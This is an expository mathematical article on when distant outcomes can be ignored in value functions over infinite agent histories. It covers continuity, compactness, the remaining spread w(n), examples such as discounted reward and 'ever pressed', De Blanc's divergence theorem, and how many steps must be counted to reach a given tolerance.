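# When an agent's distant outcomes can be ignored: continuity conditions on value functions over infinite histories

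## Infinite histories and the condition on their values

A value function over infinite histories assigns a number to every endless record of what an agent did and observed. Such functions appear in reinforcement learning, where the number is usually a total of rewards, and in the economic theory of games that have no last round. Nobody sees an entire infinite record, so anyone judging an agent this way must ask whether a long but finite run is enough. The answer depends on a condition called continuity. Roughly, it requires that two records that agree for long enough have nearly equal values. Economists call a version of it continuity at infinity, which Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, trace to work by Fudenberg and Levine in 1983.

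### Agents, environments and expected value

At each discrete time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set and then receives an observation from another finite set. A history is an infinite sequence of these action-observation pairs, and its prefix of length n is its first n pairs. The names vary between fields. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses "history" for finite sequences and "destiny" for infinite ones, while *Markov Decision Problems* calls infinite sequences of states and actions "plays".

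A policy is a rule that takes the prefix so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment takes the prefix and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible observation. Both may use the entire prefix. For example, a lever might pay out only if the agent did not pull it last time. Nothing here requires the Markov property, the assumption in much of reinforcement learning that the current state alone determines what can happen next.

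A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every prefix. Suppose a bird tosses a fair coin to choose between two levers, and the first lever yields seeds with probability 0.7. Then the prefix "first lever, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Each further step multiplies this probability by two more factors, one from the policy and one from the environment.

Infinite histories need slightly more care, because there are uncountably many of them as soon as the agent has two actions, and a single one often has probability zero. Probabilities are therefore usually assigned first to cylinder sets. A cylinder set contains all the histories that start with a given prefix, and its probability is the probability of that prefix. A standard theorem of measure theory extends these probabilities to the other events that matter, such as "the agent presses the button at some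 point". The expected value of a policy in an environment is then the average of U(h) over all histories h, weighted by their probability under that policy and environment. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) sets up policies, environments and the resulting distribution in the same way, with finite sets of actions and percepts.

Real agents eventually stop. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) allow the interaction to end after finitely many steps, so a value function must also cover finite histories. They also discuss an older approach that keeps every history infinite by treating the end as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward forever.

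### Distance between histories

The distance between two different histories is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of opening steps they share, and the distance from a history to itself is 0. Histories that differ at the first step are at distance 1, and histories that share exactly ten opening steps are at distance 1/1024. Agreement after the first difference does not reduce the distance, so two histories that differ only at the first step are still at distance 1.

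The choice of 2 is arbitrary, since any quantity that shrinks to zero as the shared prefix grows would give the same notion of closeness. In particular, the repeated halving is not a discount on the future. A value function equal to the reward at step one million gives no weight to earlier steps, yet it is continuous because two histories that share their first million steps have the same value.

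A list of histories settles on a history h if, for every n, all but finitely many members of the list share their first n steps with h. The space of histories is compact, which means that every infinite list of histories has an infinite sublist that settles on some history. This holds because there are only finitely many possible action-observation pairs, so at least one pair must occur at step one in infinitely many members of the list. We keep only those members. Some pair must occur at step two in infinitely many of them, so we keep only the members that have it, and repeat this for each later step. The chosen pairs, in order, form a history h. We then pick one member from the first round, one further along the list from the second, and so on, which gives a sublist that settles on h.

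Imagine an infinite sequence of histories in which an agent first presses a button at step 1, at step 2, and so on, with everything else the same. The sequence converges to the history in which the agent never presses the button, even though the agent presses it in every history in the sequence. Several of the difficulties with distant outcomes come from this example.

The argument depends on finiteness. If the first observation could be any whole number, a list of histories in which it is 1, then 2, then 3, and so on would have no sublist that converges. Weinstein and Yildiz also assume finitely many available moves at each point, and they get compactness from Tychonoff's theorem, a general result about products of compact spaces.

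### The parts of the condition

The full condition on a value function U has three parts.

- **Boundedness.** All the values lie between some lowest and some highest number.
- **Closedness.** If the values of some histories approach a number, then some history has exactly that number as its value.
- **Continuity.** For every history h and every tolerance e above zero, there is an n such that every history sharing its first n steps with h has a value within e of U(h).

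A set can be bounded without being closed. The numbers 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on stay between 0 and 1, but they approach 1 without reaching it, so the set has no largest member. A non-empty set that is both closed and bounded always has a largest member.

When there are finitely many actions and observations, only continuity needs to be checked, because it implies that the set of values is closed and bounded. If the values of h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on approach a number v, then by compactness some subsequence of these histories converges to a history h. By continuity the values along that subsequence approach U(h), so v equals U(h) and the set is closed. The set is also bounded, because if values grew without limit along some sequence, a subsequence would converge to a history whose finite value they would have to approach, which is impossible. The converse is false, since a function that takes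 only the values 0 and 1 has a closed and bounded set of values however erratically it depends on the far future.

Continuity also has an equivalent limit form, which is often easier to use. U is continuous if, whenever a list of histories h₁, h₂, h₃, … settles on h, the values U(h₁), U(h₂), U(h₃), … approach U(h). If the version with tolerances failed at some h for some e, then for every n there would be a history that shares its first n steps with h but whose value is more than e away from U(h). Those histories would settle on h without their values approaching U(h), so the limit form would fail too.

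Wyeth and Hutter state the limit form in terms of best and worst continuations. After the first n steps of h, the value has an upper and a lower limit over all the ways the record might continue. The range between these limits cannot widen as n grows, since fewer continuations remain possible. Continuity at h means that both limits converge to U(h). This is probably the most natural reading for an evaluator, because the range is exactly how much the value can still vary after n steps of watching. If the range does not shrink, watching longer does not help. Wyeth and Hutter impose the condition because they want a best policy to exist.

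### What "depends only on finite prefixes" means

Continuity means that, for any tolerance, some finite prefix of a history fixes the history's value to within that tolerance. People often summarize this by saying that the value depends only on finite prefixes, which can be misread as the much stronger claim that some fixed number of steps determines the value exactly.

Let the reward at each step be 0 or 1, and give the reward at step t the weight 2⁻ᵗ. After ten steps, all the remaining rewards together can add at most 1/1024 to the total. But no finite number of steps determines the total exactly, since changing only the reward at step 500 changes the total by 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Counting the possible values also shows this. With two actions and three observations, there are 6¹⁰ prefixes of length ten, or about 60 million, so a function that depends only on the first ten steps has at most that many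 values, whereas the weighted total can take every value between 0 and 1.

Continuity also follows from requiring that a program can approximate the value function. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* considers a program that reads a description of the world bit by bit, prints a number within e of its value, and halts. The program reads only finitely many bits before halting, and any two descriptions that share those bits get the same printed number, so their values differ by at most 2e. If such a program exists for every e > 0, the value function is continuous. The essay treats this as a drawback of requiring computability, because it excludes some preferences that look sensible.

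Continuity puts no limit on how large n may be. For a tolerance of one per cent, n could be ten steps or ten billion. The definition also allows n to differ from one history to another, whereas Weinstein and Yildiz require a single number of steps that works for all histories. For one value function, with finitely many actions and observations, the two conditions are equivalent.

### Two readings of "closed and bounded"

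The phrase "closed and bounded" is ambiguous when applied to value functions in the plural. It can describe the set of numbers that one function takes, as in the condition above, or it can describe a set of functions. For example, an evaluator who is unsure which value function is right might have a set of candidates, and might measure the gap between two candidates by the largest difference in the values they give to any one history. The evaluator can then ask whether the set of candidates is closed and bounded.

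The two readings differ because a closed and bounded set of numbers is compact, but a closed and bounded set of functions need not be. For each k, let Uₖ be 1 if the agent presses the button at step k and 0 otherwise. The set of these functions is bounded because all their values lie between 0 and 1. Any two of the functions are distance 1 apart, because some history contains a press at one of the two steps and not at the other, so the set is closed and no infinite subsequence converges. Each Uₖ depends only on the first k steps, but no single number of steps is enough to determine all of the functions.

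This set is not equicontinuous, meaning that we cannot always find, for a given history and tolerance, one prefix length that works for every function in the set. Weinstein and Yildiz's definition includes a strong form of equicontinuity, because it does not let the number of steps depend on the payoff function. They note in a footnote that this is stronger than requiring each function to be continuous. If functions instead count as close when they nearly agree at finitely many chosen histories, then the set of all functions with values from 0 to 1 is compact, though many of them are not continuous. So the compactness of a set of value functions does not show that any particular member is continuous.

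### Five value functions

Five examples cover most of what can happen. In two of them, the agent receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1 with its observation at each step t. In the other three, the agent can press a button at any step.

*Discounted reward* is the standard choice in reinforcement learning. It fixes a number g between 0 and 1 and sets

U(h) = g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

With g = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, the total is 9. Authors often rescale the sum so that it cannot exceed 1, which doesn't change how histories compare. Wyeth and Hutter allow any non-negative weights with a finite sum.

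*Late button* gives a history the value 1 − 1/n if the agent first presses the button at step n, and 0 if it never presses. Waiting one more step always improves the outcome, provided the agent eventually presses. Hutter (2006) used this example in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* to show what can go wrong for an agent with no final step, and Wyeth and Hutter repeat it as a warning.

*Ever pressed*, which comes from the procrastination paradox, has value 1 if the agent presses the button at any step and 0 if it never does. Delay does not lower the value unless the agent delays forever. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* gives the two values as 10 and −10, which become 1 and 0 after adding 10 and dividing by 20.

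*Never pressed* swaps the two values, giving 1 if the agent never presses and 0 if it does. It is a natural way to express a prohibition, since a single press, however late, makes the value 0.

| First press at step | Late button | Ever pressed | Never pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
| never | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Long-run average reward* is the limit of the average of the first m rewards, (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m, as m grows. Hutter points out that this limit may not exist. Suppose the rewards come in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the blocks alternate between all ones and all zeros, starting with ones. The running average rises towards 2/3 by the end of each block of ones and falls back towards 1/3 by the end of each block of zeros, so it does not converge. In such cases the value is the lower limit, here 1/3.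 Changing the first million rewards does not affect the long-run average, but it could change almost the entire total of discounted reward at g = 0.9.

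## Testing whether a value function meets the condition

An evaluator can test a value function U with three checks, in this order.

1. Is U bounded, meaning that all its values lie in some finite interval?
2. Does U reach its upper and lower limits, so that some history has the highest value and some history the lowest?
3. Does the remaining spread w(n) fall to zero as n grows?

The remaining spread w(n) is the largest difference in value between any two histories that share their first n steps. If there is no largest difference, w(n) is the least upper bound of the differences.

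With finitely many actions and observations, only the third check can show that a function meets the condition. The first two are quick, and failing either is enough to reject U, but passing both does not even guarantee that U's set of values is closed. Suppose a history has value 1 if the agent first presses a button at step 1, value 1/2 − 1/(2n) if it first presses at a later step n, and value 0 if it never presses. This function attains its minimum of 0 and maximum of 1, but the values 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, ... approach 1/2, which is not the value of any history.

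The remaining spread w(n) never rises as n grows, because two histories that share their first n + 1 steps also share their first n. To show that it falls to zero, we look for an upper bound that depends only on n and shrinks to zero. To show that it does not, we look for a fixed gap d above zero and, for every n, a pair of histories that share their first n steps but differ in value by at least d. Usually the condition fails at one history, such as the one where the agent never presses the button, and each pair consists of that history and another that matches it for the first n steps.

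### Why one prefix length works for every history

The third check is whether a single prefix length works for all histories. With finitely many actions and observations, this condition is equivalent to continuity.

Suppose first that w(n) falls to zero. For any tolerance e, there is then an n for which w(n) is at most e. Any two histories that share their first n steps have values within e of each other, so U is continuous. This half of the proof does not use finiteness.

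For the other half, suppose U is continuous and fix a tolerance e. A prefix is unsettled if two histories that begin with it differ in value by more than e. If a prefix is unsettled, so is every shorter prefix of it. Suppose there were unsettled prefixes of every length. As in the proof of compactness, at least one of the finitely many first steps must begin unsettled prefixes of every length. Choosing each later step in the same way gives an infinite history h whose prefixes are all unsettled.

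But U is continuous at h, so some prefix of h is long enough that every history beginning with it has a value within e/2 of U(h). The values of any two such histories then differ by at most e, so that prefix is not unsettled, which is a contradiction. Therefore, at some length n, no prefix is unsettled, and w(n) is at most e. Since e was arbitrary, w(n) falls to zero.

*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025), a study of decision processes with several payoffs at once, derives the same equivalence from the compactness of the space of histories. The proof shows that a suitable n exists but not how large it is.

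The third check also makes the first two redundant, since in this finite setting continuity already implies a closed and bounded set of values.

### The five examples

*Discounted reward* passes. Two histories that share n steps can differ only in their rewards from step n + 1 onwards, and those rewards are worth at most

gⁿ⁺¹ + gⁿ⁺² + gⁿ⁺³ + … = gⁿ⁺¹/(1 − g).

The difference is this large when one history continues with rewards of 1 forever and the other with rewards of 0. For g = 0.9, that difference is 9 at the start, about 3.1 after ten steps and about 0.05 after fifty.

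Kozachinskiy (2020), in *Continuous Positional Payoffs*, proves a more general result in which the discount factor may depend on what has just happened, for example 0.9 after an ordinary observation and 0.5 after an alarm. If two histories share their first n steps, the difference between their values is the product of the first n factors times the difference between the values that the same function gives to the remaining steps. If c is the largest factor, then w(n) is at most cⁿ times w(0). This falls to zero because there are finitely many factors, each below 1, so c is below 1. The argument would not work with infinitely many factors approaching 1.

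*Late button* is bounded but fails the second check, because its values approach 1 without reaching it. It would fail the third check too. After n steps without a press, the agent might never press, for a value of 0, or it might press at some enormously late step, for a value as close to 1 as we like. So w(n) is 1 for every n. (This function also leaves the agent without a best policy, a problem for a later section.)

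*Ever pressed* takes only the values 0 and 1, so its set of values is closed and bounded. But after any number of steps without a press, both values are still possible, so w(n) stays at 1 and the function fails the condition. *Never pressed* also fails, because swapping 0 and 1 does not change the difference between them.

*Long-run average reward* also has a closed and bounded set of values, since every number from 0 to 1 is the long-run average of some sequence of zeros and ones. After any prefix, the rewards could be 1 forever or 0 forever, so w(n) is again 1 for every n.

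| Value function | Bounded | Reaches its limits | w(n) | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | yes | yes | gⁿ⁺¹/(1 − g) | yes |
| Late button | yes | no | 1 for every n | no |
| Ever pressed | yes | yes | 1 for every n | no |
| Never pressed | yes | yes | 1 for every n | no |
| Long-run average | yes | yes | 1 for every n | no |

The last three rows are the reason that an evaluator cannot stop after the second check.

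Two of these failures follow from general rules that save work. The long-run average is prefix-independent, Kozachinskiy's term for a function whose value stays the same when any finite number of opening steps is removed. He notes that such a function is continuous only if it gives every history the same value. For any two histories a and b, a history that follows a for n steps and then runs through b from its beginning has the value of b, however large n is. As n grows, these combined histories converge to a, so a continuous function must give a and b the same value.

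The other rule covers functions whose only values are 0 and 1. If such a function is continuous, then w(n) is at most 1/2 for some n. Since the only possible differences are 0 and 1, w(n) must then be exactly 0, so the first n steps decide the value. A yes-or-no goal therefore passes only if its outcome is always decided by some fixed deadline, as with "press the button within 1,000 steps" but not "press the button eventually". *Games with infinite past* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan, 2025) uses the same fact for games that have a last stage but no first one. In these games, the rule that determines whose turn it is can be continuous only if it ignores everything before some stage.

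These verdicts assume that any action and any observation can follow any prefix. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* instead counts only the histories that a given decision process allows, which can change the verdict. If the environment removes the button after step 100, *ever pressed* has a remaining spread of zero from step 100 onwards. The equivalence proof still works because a history is impossible only if one of its finite prefixes is impossible, so the limit of a sequence of possible histories is also possible. An evaluator who knows the environment may therefore be able to pass a function that fails in general, but the same function may fail in a different environment.

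### Why the values must be bounded

With finitely many actions and observations, an unbounded function is never continuous, so failing the first check ends the test. Allowing infinite values can make an unbounded function count as continuous, but w(n) can still be infinite. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* allows them for the total cost of reaching a target, where every step has a positive cost and the total is infinite if the agent never arrives. It counts this function as continuous because the total grows past every number, and so approaches the infinite value, as arrival comes later and later. But someone who has watched for n steps without seeing the agent arrive cannot rule out any sufficiently large total, so w(n) is infinite.

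When values are unbounded, a policy's expected value may also not exist. Suppose that for each positive whole number k, an environment produces a history worth 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Each k adds 2ᵏ × 2⁻ᵏ = 1 to the expected value, so the sum grows without limit. De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that an agent cannot dismiss such environments if it gives every computable environment a nonzero probability.

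His agent does not know its environment, which is a function that maps the agent's actions so far to the next observation. He makes two main assumptions.

- **The prior.** The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a program can compute. There is also a program that takes the description of such an environment and returns a positive lower bound on its probability. For example, the bound might be 2⁻ⁱ for the environment that the i-th program computes.
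- **The value function.** The value depends only on the observations. A program can inspect a prefix and sometimes certify that every history beginning with it is worth at least some number, and there is no upper limit to the numbers it can certify.

One function that meets the second assumption assigns each history the number of the step at which an alarm first sounds, or 0 if it never sounds. If the first 999 steps are silent and the alarm sounds at the next step, the value is 1,000 whatever happens later.

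The proof constructs environments whose values grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Given any number m, a program can search through prefixes until it finds one with a certified value of at least m. The program can then act as an environment that produces the observations in that prefix whatever the agent does. Describing this environment requires only a description of m, and a short program can print a very large number.

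De Blanc makes this precise with a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. For every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. If some computable f stayed above B, one could write a program that finds its own position n in the list and prints f(n). B(n) would then be at least f(n), which is a contradiction.

One divided by the lower bound on an environment's probability is computable, so the values of the constructed environments must exceed it infinitely often. For example, such an environment with a probability of one in a billion would have a value of at least a billion. Each of these environments contributes at least 1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many of them, so the sum cannot converge.

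Gathering evidence first does not help, because the construction can start from whatever the agent has already seen. An environment that gave those observations probability 1 never becomes less probable once the agent sees them.

The expected value of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. It is undefined if the values are also unbounded below in the same way. In either case, the agent cannot use expected values to choose between policies. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem and suggests that a bounded function may be the simplest, since its expected values always converge.

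The theorem depends heavily on both assumptions. In a known environment, an unbounded function can be harmless. If a policy tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to press a button, the step of the first press has no upper bound, but its expected value is 2. An unbounded function can also be harmless if it doesn't meet the certification requirement. De Blanc's example values a sequence of observations by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. This function is unbounded, but the expected value of any policy is finite. So the result is mainly a warning to someone who wants to evaluate agents across all computable environments at once. Boundedness is very useful for that purpose, though *ever pressed* shows that it does not limit the influence of the far future.

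### Value functions that a program can compute

An evaluator doesn't need to calculate w(n) if they have a program that can approximate the value function to any tolerance. A program that halts has read only finitely many steps of a history, so the value function is continuous, as *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues.

De Blanc's definition of a computable value function leads to the same result because his program reads a prefix of a history h and returns lower and upper bounds on the value of every history that begins with that prefix. Both bounds approach U(h) as the program reads more of h. De Blanc's theorem requires only that a program can certify the value function's high values, not that the function is computable. The alarm function above meets this requirement but is not continuous.

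Ziegler points out in lecture slides that a program's running time limits how far into its input it can read. If the program halts on every input from a compact space, a single time limit covers all those inputs at each level of precision. The worst-case running time of a scoring program is therefore an upper limit on the number of steps in the history that matter, though it is often much higher than the actual number.

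*The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy's research plan for a mathematical theory of agents, uses the result in passing. It considers computable functions that give each infinite history a value between 0 and 1, and remarks that they are automatically continuous. A reader with the username Frank_R objected with a proposed counterexample. Consider infinite sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. If a sequence s₁, s₂, s₃, … contains no 2, its value is

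s₁/4 + s₂/8 + s₃/16 + …

which lies between 0 and 1/2. If it contains a 2 anywhere, its value is 3/4.

This function is not continuous. The sequence of all zeros has value 0, but any finite number of zeros followed by a 2 has value 3/4. The function is also not computable, because a program that has seen only zeros can never rule out a later 2. It was mistaken for computable because it looks like a weighted sum, for which a program can stop early because the remaining terms are small.

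Suppose some program computed the value to within 1/4. Given the sequence of all zeros, it must halt after reading some number m of symbols and print a number no greater than 1/4. Given m zeros followed by a 2, it reads the same m symbols and prints the same number. But the correct value is now 3/4, so the program is wrong by at least 1/2. This argument requires a tolerance below 3/8, because with a larger or equal tolerance a program could print 3/8 for every sequence without reading anything and always be close enough.

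Frank_R accepted the correction and wrote out a proof of Kosoy's original statement. The attempted counterexample is *ever pressed* with the symbol 2 as the press. The same reasoning shows that no program can approximate *ever pressed* to within, say, 1/4 on every history, because a program can confirm a press once it has happened but can never rule out a future one.

The converse is false, so a function can meet the condition even if it has no scoring program. For example, suppose we number all computer programs, and a reward at step t adds 2⁻ᵗ to the value if the t-th program eventually halts and nothing if it runs forever. Rewards after step n add at most 2⁻ⁿ in total, so this function is continuous. But no program can approximate it to every tolerance. If one could, we could give it the history whose only reward comes at step t and tell from the result whether the t-th program halts.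 That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

### When there are infinitely many possible observations

The equivalence between continuity and a falling w(n) needs a finite set of possible steps. It fails, for example, when the first observation can be any whole number k from 1 upwards, every later step has a reward of 0 or 1, and the value of the history is the reward at step k + 1.

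Each history's value depends only on a finite prefix, so U is continuous at every history. For example, if the first observation is 7, the first eight steps determine the value. But no single prefix length works for all histories. For any n, take two histories whose first observation is n and which differ only in the reward at step n + 1. They share their first n steps but have values 0 and 1, so w(n) is 1 for every n.

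The earlier proof breaks down here because it requires a first step that begins unsettled prefixes of every length, and no such step exists. With a tolerance of 1/2, there are unsettled prefixes of every length, but those that start with the observation 7 have length at most seven, those that start with 1,000 have length at most 1,000, and so on.

When the set of observations is infinite, a value function can pass the third check but fail one or both of the first two. If the value is the first observation k, then w(1) is 0 because the first step determines the value, but the values are unbounded. If the value is 1 − 1/k, then w(1) is again 0 and the values are bounded, but no history reaches their upper limit of 1. An evaluator therefore has to carry out the first two checks separately.

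For this reason, economists who study games with infinitely many possible moves state continuity and continuity at infinity as separate requirements. *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?* (2019) assumes that payoffs are bounded and continuous, and adds continuity at infinity, which is the condition that w(n) falls to zero. *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015) calls continuity at infinity standard for games without a final round and notes that all discounted repeated games satisfy it. In games with infinitely many moves, ordinary continuity may also mean that a small change in a move, such as raising a price by a cent, has a small effect on the payoff. Under that definition, neither ordinary continuity nor continuity at infinity implies the other.

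A program that halts here has still read only finitely many steps, so a computable function is still continuous, but there may be no single time limit for all histories. Grigorieff and Valarcher (2012) study programs that read infinite sequences of whole numbers and print a whole number. They point out that although each answer depends on a finite "critical" part of the input, there is in general no way to find that part without reading an arbitrarily larger one. They prove that when the critical part never exceeds a fixed size, some program can compute the answer from at most roughly the square of that number of entries.

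A value function that depends on a limited number of entries can still depend on entries that come arbitrarily late. In the example above, the value always depends on just two entries, the first observation and the reward at the step it specifies. An evaluator who can look up any step directly needs only two look-ups, but one who has to watch the history unfold may have to wait arbitrarily long.

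The loss of compactness causes the failure, but the space of histories can be compact even when the set of possible observations is infinite. If each observation is the position of a dial between 0 and 1, and two histories count as close when their early dial positions are close, then the space of histories is compact. Every function that is continuous in this sense therefore has a remaining spread that falls to zero.

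## Finding how many steps must be counted

If a value function is continuous, then for any tolerance e above zero, the remaining spread w(n) eventually falls to e or below. The first n at which this happens is the cutoff for e. An evaluator who stops watching at the cutoff knows the value of the history to within e, whatever happens next.

The calculation is simplest when the value is a weighted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to 1. As with discounted reward, w(n) is then the total weight of the steps after n. If the environment rules out the highest or lowest rewards, this total is only an upper bound on w(n). For example, if rewards never fall below 0.4, w(n) is at most 0.6 times the total.

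### Cutoffs for common weights

*Geometric weights* give step t the weight (1 − g)gᵗ⁻¹, which makes the total value equal to discounted reward divided by its largest possible value. The weights after step n sum to gⁿ, so w(n) = gⁿ. Setting this equal to e gives a cutoff of ln e / ln g, rounded up. For g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this is 4.605/0.01005 = 458.2, so the evaluator must count 459 steps. For g = 0.999 and the same e, the cutoff is 4,603.

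Many authors leave the weights unscaled, which changes the formula. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) uses the weights 1, g, g² and so on, and bounds the uncounted part by gⁿ/(1 − g). With g = 0.99, bringing that bound down to 0.01 takes 917 steps, compared with 459 when the weights are scaled. The counts differ because the unscaled total can reach 100, which makes 0.01 only a ten-thousandth of the range. Stating a tolerance as a share of the range of values is safer.

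*Weights of 1/(t(t + 1))* each equal 1/t − 1/(t + 1). In the sum from step n + 1 onwards, everything cancels except 1/(n + 1), so w(n) = 1/(n + 1). A tolerance of 0.01 requires counting 99 steps.

*Weights proportional to 1/(t(ln t)²)*, starting at t = 2, shrink only slightly faster than 1/t. *Decimal expansion of Sum_{n>=2} 1/(n log(n)^2)* (Cami, 2006) gives their sum before scaling as about 2.10974. Comparing the sum after step n with an integral shows that it is approximately 1/ln n, so w(n), the fraction of the total weight that falls after step n, is about 1/(2.11 ln n). For w(n) to fall to 0.01, ln n must reach 47.4, so n must be about 3.8 × 10²⁰. Counting that many steps at a billion per second would take more than 12,000 years.

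*Weights proportional to 1/t* have no finite sum, so no scaling can make them sum to 1. For every n, the n terms from 1/(n + 1) to 1/(2n) are each at least 1/(2n), so together they add at least 1/2 to the total. A history with a reward of 1 at every step would have an infinite value, so this function fails the first check of the previous section.

| Weights | w(n) | Cutoff at 10% | Cutoff at 1% | Cutoff at 0.1% |
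|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, g = 0.9 | 0.9ⁿ | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| Geometric, g = 0.99 | 0.99ⁿ | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| Geometric, g = 0.999 | 0.999ⁿ | 2,302 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 1/(n + 1) | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 1/(t(ln t)²), scaled | about 1/(2.11 ln n) | 114 | about 4 × 10²⁰ | about 7 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| 1/t | infinite | none | none | none |

The number of extra steps needed for greater precision depends heavily on the weights. Halving the tolerance adds about 69 steps for geometric weights with g = 0.99, roughly doubles the cutoff for 1/(t(t + 1)), and roughly squares it for the logarithmic weights. Step 2 alone carries 49% of the total for the logarithmic weights, and their 10% cutoff comes sooner than it does for g = 0.99. Because a small cutoff at a loose tolerance can become very large at a tighter one, an evaluator has to calculate the cutoff at the tolerance they need.

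### How small the tolerance should be

The tolerance e should be smaller than the difference between agents that the evaluator needs to detect. Suppose two agents earn a and b from the counted steps. The uncounted steps add between 0 and e to each, so the true difference lies within e of a − b. If the first agent is better by more than e, its counted score must also be higher.

Proving which agent is better takes slightly more steps than ranking them correctly. Without knowing the true difference d, we can be sure of the order only when the counted scores differ by more than e, which is guaranteed only when d exceeds 2e. For d = 0.02 and g = 0.99, counting 390 steps is enough to rank the agents correctly, and counting 459 is enough to prove the ranking.

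The same reasoning applies to expected values. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that for every policy and environment, ignoring later rewards changes the expected value by at most the weight of the ignored steps. Estimating an expected value from a limited number of runs adds sampling error, so the error from ignoring later steps must be smaller than the total error allowed. Yorulmaz and colleagues similarly split their allowed error equally between the uncounted steps and a learning algorithm.

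A cutoff also limits the extra loss from planning only finitely many steps ahead. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) considers a problem in which each step brings a loss between 0 and some maximum L, and each step's loss counts g times as much as the one before. A plan that is optimal for the first T steps loses no more over those steps than the best infinite policy does. Whatever actions follow, the later losses total at most L·gᵀ/(1 − g), so the plan's total loss exceeds the best policy's by at most that amount.

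### A cutoff can exist without being short

For any fixed number of steps N, some continuous value function puts 99% of its weight after step N. Geometric weights with g equal to the N-th root of 0.99 do this, because gᴺ = 0.99. With N at one million, g is about 0.99999999. An evaluator who watches a million steps of such an agent has seen 1% of the weight, and the cutoff for a tolerance of 0.01 is about 460 million steps. The function's weights still fall steadily, and it passes every check.

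The continuity of the value function therefore doesn't determine how distant outcomes must be before they can be ignored, so that distance has to be found from w(n).

A short cutoff at one tolerance does not guarantee a short cutoff at a smaller one. Weights proportional to 1/(t · ln t · (ln ln t)²), starting at t = 3, have a sum of about 38.41. The 1% cutoff is only about 740,000 steps, because step 3 alone carries 89% of the weight. *Decimal expansion of Sum_{k>=3} 1/(k log k (log log k)^2)* (Wilson, 2006) quotes 10 to the power 3.14 × 10⁸⁶ as the number of terms needed to get the sum right to two decimal places, a tolerance of about 0.013% of the total.

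Adding up weights on a computer cannot show whether a cutoff exists, so the evaluator needs a proof that the sum is finite. If we remove the square from the last factor, the sum becomes infinite, but Wilson also quotes the result that the running total passes 10 only after a googolplex of terms (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰). On any real machine the total would appear to have converged, even though the remaining weights always add up to infinity.

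A longer cutoff can raise the bound on training time far more than proportionally. Yorulmaz and colleagues study several agents that learn independently in one game, and they replace the infinite game with its first L steps. Their upper bound on the number of training episodes has an exponent of about L. For a target accuracy of 0.01 in their unscaled units, L is 73 at g = 0.9 and 986 at g = 0.99. Learning may be faster in practice, but at g = 0.99 the bound is too large to be useful.

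### Counting from a later step

The cutoffs so far assume that the evaluator cares about value from step 1. Sometimes the evaluator instead wants to know how well an agent that has already run for a long time will do from now on.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) deals with a version of this problem in training environments that stop each run after a fixed number of steps T. A value estimated near step T would miss most of the rewards that should follow, so the method continues each run past T until the remaining discounted rewards fall within a chosen tolerance. With T = 1,000, g = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1% of the largest possible total, the run lasts 1,459 steps. The extra 459 steps are the ordinary geometric cutoff and would be the same for any T.

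Other weights need a more general measure, the effective horizon. Hutter defined it as the number of further steps after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. Leike replaces the half with any fraction e, so the effective horizon at age t is the smallest H for which the weight remaining at step t + H is at most e times the weight remaining at step t. The weight remaining at a step includes that step's own weight, so at age 1 the effective horizon equals the cutoff.

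For geometric weights, the effective horizon is the same at every age. For 1/(t(t + 1)), the weight remaining at step t is 1/t, so H must satisfy t/(t + H) ≤ e, which gives H = t(1/e − 1), rounded up if necessary. At 1% this is 99t, or 99,000 steps for an agent of age 1,000. For steeper power weights, the horizon is still roughly proportional to age, but the multiple is smaller, about 9t for weights of 1/t³. For the logarithmic weights, the horizon grows much faster. At 1% it is roughly t¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰⁰ steps at age 1,000.

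With weights 1/(t(t + 1)), 99 steps are enough when counting from step 1, but an agent of age 1,000 needs 99,000 more because the tolerance is applied to a smaller total. Measured from step 1, everything from step 1,000 onwards is worth at most 0.001, so an evaluator with a tolerance of 0.01 can ignore it. The effective horizon rescales that 0.001 to 1 and counts the steps needed until at most 1% of it remains. It is the right measure for judging whether an old agent still acts well, but not for judging its life as a whole.

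Hutter notes that with geometric weights the designer must fix a time scale in advance, and that every horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. With g = 0.95, an agent plans only about 10 to 20 steps ahead throughout its life. With power weights, the agent looks further ahead as it ages, so the designer doesn't have to fix a time scale.

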